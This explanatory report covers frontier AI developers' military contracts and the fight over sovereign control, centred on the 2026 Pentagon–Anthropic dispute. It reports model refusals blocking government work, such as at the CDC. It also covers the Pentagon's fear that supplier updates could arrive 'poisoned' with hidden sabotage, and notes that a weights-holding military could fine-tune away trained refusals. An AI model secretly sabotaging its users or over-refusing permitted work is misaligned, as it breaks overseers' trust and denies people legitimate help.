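# Frontier AI Developers' Defense Contracts and Militaries' Demand for Sovereign Control

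## What sovereign control of a military AI model means

Since 2024 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have moved into work for the US military and intelligence agencies. Unlike a truck or a rifle, a model can remain partly under the seller's control after the sale. Depending on how the company delivers the model, the company may be able to read what an officer types, change how the model answers, or turn it off. A state has sovereign control over a model when it decides, without another party's consent, what the model does, whether it keeps running, who sees the data, how the model changes and whether newer versions arrive.

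Two events in 2026 made this a political question. In February the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) broke with Anthropic because the company would not lift its ban on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute was about what a supplier may forbid. In June a US order cut foreign users off from two models, which showed that a supplier's home government can end the supply altogether.

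### The model and the rules around it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text until they can summarise, translate and write it. A model with access to other software can also carry out tasks with little supervision. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Running the model requires the weights and enough computers, so anyone who lacks either has to send their questions to someone who has both.

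Engineers cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, as they can with ordinary program code, so buyers mostly learn what a model does by asking it questions and judging the answers. The usual way to make a lasting change to a model's behaviour is to train it more. Fine-tuning is a round of training on chosen examples, much shorter than the original training, that alters the weights. An army might fine-tune a model on its own report formats, or on the kind of request the original model refused.

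In Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three safeguards that can keep a user of the commercial version of Claude from getting an answer. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and a model trained this way may refuse a request. Separate software monitors for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes. Anthropic's usage policy also sets rules on what customers may do with the model.

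These limits differ in strength. A trained refusal remains part of the model wherever its weights are copied, while monitoring software gives the supplier control only where the supplier can see or steer that software. A usage policy is a contract term. Lin calls the one for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

A model's limits can obstruct a government user even when no one intends it. In a small case from 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests malice or negligence, but the agency needed its supplier's help to get its work done.

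### Five elements of control

Sovereign control breaks down into five elements, and a military can hold some of them while it lacks others.

- Use: who decides which tasks the military may give the model.
- Continuity: who can cut off the supply.
- Secrecy: who sees the questions and the data.
- Modification: who can inspect the model and retrain it.
- Renewal: who decides whether newer versions arrive.

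These depend heavily on how the supplier delivers the model. Intelligence work is a good test because Anthropic lists intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, and Fortune (2024) reported that spy agencies want help with their growing amounts of classified information but fear leaks and hacking. Suppose an analyst has two weeks of intercepted messages and a file of rail freight records, and wants to know whether a neighbouring country's armoured brigade is about to move. If it is, she will ask which of the brigade's fuel depots, if lost, would delay it most.

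### The analyst's task under four arrangements

In the supplier's ordinary cloud, the model runs on computers that the supplier owns or rents, and the analyst reaches it over the internet like any business customer. The supplier holds nearly every element of control. Its software can screen both questions and may block the one about fuel depots. It can also replace the model, tighten its rules or close the account.

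Security rules would keep the intercepts out of such a system, so at best the analyst could work from the freight records. Even then, her exchange with the model could be more secret than anything she put into it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a similar hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom. In it, an AI system combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to assess which units are vulnerable, an assessment that no single document contained.

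A government cloud region is a separate computing environment that a cloud company runs for public bodies under stricter rules. In an early version, Microsoft kept the models in its commercial cloud and built a secured connection to them from Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies. The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 hold sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 hold classified data. The analyst can load her intercepts if the region is cleared for them.

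What the supplier keeps in a government cloud depends on the deal, and two deals for national security work are far apart. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment on classified networks in which OpenAI runs the "safety stack", its own layer of protective software. That includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, which the company can update. OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved, and the company says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Under that arrangement the depot question passes through filters that the supplier controls. (This is OpenAI's own account, though it quotes parts of the contract.)

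Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, which reaches the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. This evidence comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, an interested witness, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. So knowing only that a model runs in a government cloud reveals little about who controls it. The Pentagon has not settled the matter for future deals. In October 2026 it ordered a study that will look at, among other things, how vendors should reach customer data on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

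An air-gapped deployment, which can still be a cloud, runs on computers with no connection to outside networks, including the supplier's. In May 2024, after about 18 months of work, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its isolated cloud for top-secret US work, Defense One reported in *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). The model was intended for drafting, coding and analysis. A Microsoft executive told Fortune that no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before. Microsoft (2025) announced in January 2025 that the model had been authorised for operational use.

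Google sells a version that is installed in the customer's own building. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff download the software on a connected machine, carry it in on a portable drive and compare its checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, to check that nobody has tampered with it. Palmer (2025), a vice-president at Google's public sector business, announced that the system was cleared for Secret data at Impact Level 6.

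Inside such a room the analyst can load everything she has, and nobody at the supplier can see her questions or stop the machine from outside. She may still meet a refusal on the fuel depots, because the refusal is trained into the weights. Her own engineers may be unable to remove it, since owning the server need not give them access to the weights. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a report on a commercial appliance available through the firm Cirrascale, describes a protected computing environment that keeps the model closed even to someone with physical possession of the hardware. A new version arrives through a brief private connection, or someone unplugs the server, wipes it and delivers another. Both routes need the supplier's cooperation. Military contracts may or may not contain the same lock, but the product shows that a customer can keep its questions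 secret from the supplier and still be unable to modify the model.

A military gets the most control when it holds the model's weights. The supplier may give them to one customer under contract, or the military may download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Google Cloud says that organisations that had to keep their data on their own premises could long use only open-source models, and usually had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. Google was selling an alternative, so it had reason to stress this burden.

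The analyst's unit can now run the model where it likes, fine-tune it on years of past reports and train away the refusal. A licence may still forbid some of this, but the supplier has no built-in way to detect it. The unit has no right to the supplier's next model, so if that model is much better and the supplier withholds it, the analyst keeps working with the old one.

### Leverage without an off switch

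The litigation over Claude centered on the aspects of control that remain in dispute once a supplier can no longer see or access its model. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington in a filing that it had no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). On March 17 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

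After that retreat, the remaining worry was about new versions of the model. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a company patches ordinary software; it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it operationally. The Northern District of California found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage, and noted that the record did not discuss why such tests would fail to catch hidden biases. The government does not seem to have made its case against Anthropic. But customers of any closed model still depend on the supplier, because they must either accept the new version it has trained or stay with the old one.

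On September 25 a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to the Pentagon's fear and upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one, under a statute with a broader definition of supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as "manipulating" its design, whatever the motive. The Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" more such manipulation.

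Lawyers at National Law Review think the reasoning would also apply to a supplier that can cut off access for non-payment or push out software updates. If they are right, US law lets the government exclude a supplier for having ordinary commercial powers over continuity and renewal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which remained open in November.

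Continuity can also fail without any action by the supplier. In this case, the customer's own government ordered Claude removed. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* cites an estimate that replacing it would take at least three months. It quotes Defense One's explanation that operators would have to rebuild the data feeds, rethink real-time sharing with intelligence agencies and check that the substitute performed as expected. In March the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to make the change. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 11 it was close to moving its classified work to other suppliers, and also reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Half a year is tolerable for a customer with several domestic suppliers to choose from, but a country with none would probably find the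 change much harder.

A military with physical access to a model's weights may still lack the legal right to modify them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic alongside older trouble over intellectual property in Project Maven, an earlier military AI system.

### Why a joint civilian project depends on the answer

A joint civilian project is a proposed body in which several states would develop frontier AI together for non-military purposes. Its members' armed forces would still want the best models. If they would accept a supplier governed jointly by several states, with no single state in command, the members could pool their money, chips and researchers. If they would not, each member that could afford it would have a reason to build a national substitute, which would draw on the same chips and researchers and sustain the competition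 that the project might have eased. Militaries may be wary of shared governance because other members might veto a use or hold back a new version. However, the project could give them some elements of control without giving them all. If it handed over the model's weights, it would give up most of its control over use, continuity, secrecy and modification, but keep control over renewal. Whether militaries would accept such a supplier therefore depends largely on which elements they cannot do without.

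There are five main positions on sovereign control of military AI models. Some people hold that a military must control every lawful use of the models it buys, without a company veto. Others defend the supplier's right to limit military use, at least where it believes its model is unreliable or the law has fallen behind. A third group wants states to build or commission military models at home. A fourth considers that expensive and argues that a state can instead run foreign models, especially open-weight ones, under national control. A fifth thinks a joint civilian project could supply militaries on terms they would accept, or exist alongside the models they build for themselves.

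## What the Pentagon has bought from frontier AI developers since 2024

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's terms of service still banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. By the autumn of 2026, the Pentagon's internal chat platform gave staff access to models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and military analysts had used Anthropic's Claude for months in operations against Iran. The Pentagon had used separate agreements to buy chat access for its whole workforce, prototype work with the companies' engineers, and models that run on classified networks. Most of the prices that became public are upper limits, so they give little indication of what it paid.

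### How the companies came to sell to the military

Several of the companies first had to change their own rules. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. In 2025, Google reversed a ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

Meta's rules for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibit military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and for contractors that serve them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Anyone could already download Llama, so the exception changed only what these users were allowed to do with it.

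Anthropic kept limits on military use in its usage policy and sold to defense and intelligence agencies within those limits. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, note that in June 2024 the company claimed to be the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. Whether the claim is right depends on how one counts GPT-4, which Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, had put into a top-secret cloud a month earlier, but not yet for operational use.

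OpenAI, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules on military use before the Pentagon made its best-known awards in July 2025. Those contracts therefore can't have prompted the changes, though the companies may well have expected similar ones.

### What makes a model a government version

A government version may use much the same model as the public one but run on different computers, under stricter rules about the customer's data, or the developer may have trained the model to behave differently. The companies' announcements mostly concern hosting and data.

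Claude Gov is the clearest case of a government model that behaves differently from public ones. When Anthropic announced it in June 2025, the company said the model refuses less often when working with classified material, understands intelligence and defense documents better, and is stronger in languages that matter for national security. A public model may treat a classification marking as a sign that the document was leaked and decline to help, which would make it useless to an analyst whose documents all carry such markings.

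In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which let agencies run its chat product inside their own Microsoft cloud. In June 2025 the company grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government, and the military version, ChatGPT Mil, is part of that programme. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that ChatGPT Mil's data stay within the secure environment and are not used to train OpenAI's models. In its press release, the Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience" "tailored to warfighter needs", which sounds like the public ChatGPT with some adaptation.

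xAI announced Grok for Government on the day it won its Pentagon award. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, the company described it as a suite of products that makes its frontier models available to US government customers. This is a sales channel as much as a separate model. Any federal agency can order from it through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The military's edition comes from Starshield AI, another Musk brand, and lets users choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Google's product, Gemini for Government, is a specialised version of Gemini that the Pentagon has approved for controlled unclassified information, as Joint Base San Antonio explained when it arrived. That category covers government information that is sensitive without being secret.

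It is much less clear how far the OpenAI, xAI and Google versions differ from their public counterparts in what they refuse. Two documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, though both sides call them drafts and say that the final contract had no such provision. For office work the difference may hardly matter. A person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's products told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine and heavy on documents, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Few of those requests would come near what a model refuses, but a question about which fuel depots an enemy brigade depends on might. Questions of that sort belong on the classified networks.

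### The July 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses other software to work through a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement.

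A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an agreement, and the government doesn't have to spend any of it. Washington Technology reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are individual jobs under a broader contract. A company could therefore hold a $200 million award and earn little from it. OpenAI had won a similar award with a $200 million ceiling a month earlier. The Pentagon committed about $2 million of that at signing, or 1 percent, according to its contract notice.

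If all four companies had reached their contract ceilings, the Pentagon would have spent $800 million over two years. Neither the award notice nor the reporting on the contracts gives the amount it actually spent.

A developer's military income can also exceed the ceiling. When CDAO announced the awards, it was already supplying commercial models through other contracts. Military headquarters could use a range of them through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software. Other models ran inside the Pentagon's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which the defense technology company Palantir operates. Palantir presumably pays developers whose models run inside Maven, and that income need not count towards a developer's own $200 million ceiling.

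### What the companies agreed to do

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the rest shows that the Pentagon bought a good deal of the developers' time and advice along with their software.

All four agreements provide for information sharing. The Pentagon may give the companies test data from military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their best models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its strategy for using frontier AI. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. Some of these exchanges take place in classified settings.

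This means the developers advise a customer on how much of their own product to use. But they also learn how well their models handle intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, which is hard to find out without seeing the military's problems. The contracts mention "iterative refinement" of the models for this work.

The companies' engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined crisis. The companies have agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models too, so that the Pentagon is not caught by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She said the developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such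 as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessments.

Developers see their next models before anyone else does, which is a reason to ask them for forecasts, but the Pentagon needs its own experts to judge the answers, and CDAO was short of them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. In February 2026 CDAO had filled three of the ten posts authorised for its work on responsible AI, and in April 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. Other parts of the Pentagon also test models, so someone may still be checking the developers' forecasts, but CDAO's shortage of staff makes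 Khlaaf's objection harder to dismiss.

A later amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help staff install and use the system. They may be sent to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks. It is therefore too early to conclude that the two companies accepted weaker oversight.

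Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, thinks the papers cast doubt on the limits that the companies claim to have placed on military use. She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were declaring red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". But that phrase could cover a supply drone or a program that sorts maintenance requests, and agreeing to work on autonomy is different from agreeing that a model may choose whom to kill. The papers are better evidence for Goodfriend's other claim, that the developers are much more closely involved in the military's AI work than outsiders had understood. That involvement makes it harder for the Pentagon to change supplier, because it would lose both the model and the engineers who know its systems.

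### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a chat platform for unclassified work that opened on December 9, 2025 with Gemini as its only model. Workers saw a pop-up that day with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and some had not known the platform was coming.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 80,000 users at launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Within two months it had more than one million, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, which also announced that ChatGPT would join the platform. By April 2026 the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred system, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million users. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined the platform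 on August 31, when the Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million. Three weeks later, Graham (2026) reported the highest figure so far, more than two million users in one week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Constantin describes the June figure of 1.5 million as daily users. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) attributes the same figure to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, but without the word "daily". Later that month CDAO said that more than 1.6 million people had used the platform in its first six months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even at 99 million prompts, the average would be about 62 per user over six months, or between two and three a week. The June total must therefore have included many people who had tried the platform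 only a few times.

The September figure is better evidence of regular use if it counts people active in a single week. It is also larger than the total number of users the Pentagon had counted by the end of August. If the two counts are comparable, at least 300,000 people first used the platform in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

Some units report large time savings. A Pentagon task force that builds tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and another data platform worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on an agent for a cyber task. MeriTalk reports that the agent cut the time for that task from 100 hours to 15. Another of the task force's tools cut a reporting process for the 2026 World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the captain who leads the task force, and he had an incentive to pick his best examples.

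Other users are frustrated. One official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil had no API access, so other programs could not call the model directly. The official also could not build agents or use the model inside an email inbox. Yet CDAO had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by June. CDAO and the official may mean different things by "agent", which can be a chatbot with saved instructions or a program that opens files and sends messages by itself. The official seems to have wanted the second kind.

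These complaints are about missing features that the developers' ordinary business customers have, not about refusals or a supplier's usage policy. The Pentagon's own networks and security rules are probably holding those features back. A military with complete control over its model could still have this problem.

### Classified networks and the removal of Claude

Claude was in use on the classified networks long before competing models, with much of that use through Maven. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to find and organise satellite images and drone footage, which then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. The Intercept cites a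 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for target identification. Asked whether Claude had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the company's evidence in court that it cannot see what the military asks Claude.

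In February 2026 talks over extending Anthropic's contract collapsed, and the Pentagon turned to its competitors. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, where classified data are held. Noury of Military Times names SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, though Harris and Cho count eight companies. Together the companies provide chips, cloud computing and models. Reflection is a young company working on open-weight models. The agreements are for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms.

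Explaining the change, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He said the lead in AI changes hands every month, so the military could get stuck with a model that had fallen behind. The argument is sensible and would apply equally to a military that relied on a single model of its own.

Removing Claude took longer than planned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline on February 27, one day before the US and Israel attacked Iran. On September 10, after the deadline had passed, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved off Claude, and that the Maven work had done so "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September or early October for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and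 they described it as part of Maven. After the BBC asked, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

The whole process took a little over seven months, against an early estimate of at least three. Lauren Kahn, a former US defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are "not just plug and play". The Pentagon had willing replacement suppliers, ample money and an order from the top, but it was also fighting a war for much of that time, which probably made it reluctant to remove a working tool.

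There is little evidence on whether the replacements are better. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he had led the change and was not a neutral judge. A former senior defense official told the BBC that there had initially been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

Michael's latest description of the ban is slightly narrower than the Pentagon's statement in October. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", as transcribed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, though he did not say there were any.

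### What $100 million a year is worth to a developer

A $200 million ceiling spread evenly over two years comes to $100 million a year. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The revenue figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the last column is simple division. The award began in July 2025, so the first row is hypothetical and the second counts a full year for comparison.

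| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Award at its full ceiling | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $386 million | $100 million | 26% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $100 million | 2.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $50 million | 0.3% |

A contract of this size would have been a major part of Anthropic's business in 2024, when the company began selling to agencies that do classified work, but by the time of the dispute it was close to irrelevant to its finances. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported in early March that the company's sales were running at more than $19 billion a year. That works out to about $100 million every two days.

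Anthropic had more at stake with the military than the award. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $900 million would be less than 3 percent of the year's revenue, assuming second-half sales only match those in the first half. Rao worried more that customers outside the military would read the ban broadly and leave, which he thought could cost the company billions of dollars. He was asking the court for protection, so he had an incentive to estimate high.

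The Pentagon's power over Anthropic therefore came mostly from what it could do to the company's other business. Hegseth had declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) explained that this order, taken literally, would cut off Anthropic's supply of essential chips from Nvidia, which also does business with the military. The formal designation was much narrower. Anthropic argued that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left contractors free to use Claude for everything else.

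The wider damage from the ban has not shown up in Anthropic's total sales, though they might have grown faster without it. First-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. No single customer provided more than a tenth of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which limits the harm from losing any one of them. Civilian agencies also kept buying. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of October 27 that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40 percent discount on usage. Anthropic says that about 500 government organisations now use Claude, but nobody has independently verified that number.

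If the awards brought in so little, the developers must have wanted something else from them. They may have wanted a larger market later. In 2025 the Pentagon requested billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, and OpenAI has been preparing for more such work. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise it on national security, as Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* reports. The contracts also give the companies a chance to advise the Pentagon on how it should use AI, and good relations with a government that regulates them. And some of their leaders probably believe what they say about helping the US and its allies. The accounts can't show which of these motives mattered most. They make it unlikely that Anthropic kept its Pentagon work for the immediate revenue, although a developer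 as small as Anthropic was in 2024 might have had that reason.

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could do the other much harm just by ending the contract. Anthropic could afford to lose the money, and the Pentagon could slowly replace Claude because several other US developers had strong models and wanted the work. A smaller country would have less bargaining power. Spending $100 million a year on AI models would be a serious commitment for most armed forces, but losing that revenue would barely affect a developer on Anthropic's scale.

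## The case that a military must control every lawful use

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over an "all lawful uses" contract term, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. The Pentagon insisted on the term, and Anthropic would sign only with two exceptions. In the Pentagon's view, elected leaders acting within the law decide how the country uses force, and a company that sells them software has no part in that decision.

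Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this the department's purchasing policy on January 9, when he signed a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum was one of three the Pentagon issued that day to bring AI into service at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

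Hegseth also ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, which is a rule about how suppliers train their models. Because the "any lawful use" rule applies to contract terms, a supplier could comply with it and still sell a model that refuses some requests.

### The argument against a company veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that company executives lack the authority to set military policy. Voters elect a president, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, and courts and military lawyers apply them. Executives have no such mandate, but they would be making military policy if they could forbid something the law allows. Hegseth wrote on X in February that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

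This view leaves legal limits in place, since a contract can't make an illegal strike legal. A government can also hold this view without wanting to do either of the things Anthropic forbade. It may not want to ask a vendor's permission, especially when vendors change their rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all recently loosened their rules on military use, and they could tighten them again.

Reliability is a further worry. An analyst might ask a model which fuel depot an enemy brigade most depends on. If the model answered such questions in every exercise but refuses during the war, she loses time when she has least of it, and her unit may have stopped training people to do the work by hand. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, noted that restrictions built into Claude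 had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. The best-documented case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude for work unrelated to combat.

Hegseth's memorandum weakens the reliability argument. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far a model does what people intend it to do. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. A department that moves this fast is already accepting models that will sometimes fail during an operation, and a refusal is one kind of failure. The Pentagon could answer that a trained refusal differs from a mistake because the supplier chose it. That's a fair answer, but it relies on the argument about authority rather than the one about reliability.

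The Pentagon's most practical argument is that an officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't spend them persuading a company to allow an exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, in a negotiating session on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The officer may not know whom to call, and the person who answers may want to consult a lawyer first.

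Michael described this arrangement as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The phone call came up because Anthropic was offering exceptions. This made its position more flexible than a flat ban, but a commander in a hurry can't use that kind of flexibility.

Someone has to interpret even a limit that has no exceptions. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. The account in the Northern District of California is milder. An unnamed Anthropic executive had said something about the operation to a software vendor, but Michael could point to no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection before the department took any action against the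 company. The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere, but it does show how a supplier's limits can create doubt in the middle of an operation, even when the supplier turns out not to object.

The case depends on what counts as "lawful". The Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law permits, and an "all lawful uses" term leaves the military free to act where the law has gaps. Anthropic argued that surveillance law has such a gap because lawmakers didn't write it with AI in mind. A defender of the Pentagon's position would say that Congress should fill the gap. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone should restrain the military until Congress does.

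### How the dispute unfolded

The demand predated Hegseth's memorandum. In the fall of 2025, while discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its rules for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

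Michael traded emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from early December until March 4. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted to. During the talks, Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

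The two men met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing about Claude being insecure or open to sabotage. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

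Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. They were still consistent as bargaining tactics, since either might have got the Pentagon Claude without the limits.

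Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei accepted in his statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said the company could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. In his view, the department's authority did not oblige Anthropic to sell for every purpose.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X, along with his much broader order that military contractors end all business with the company. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

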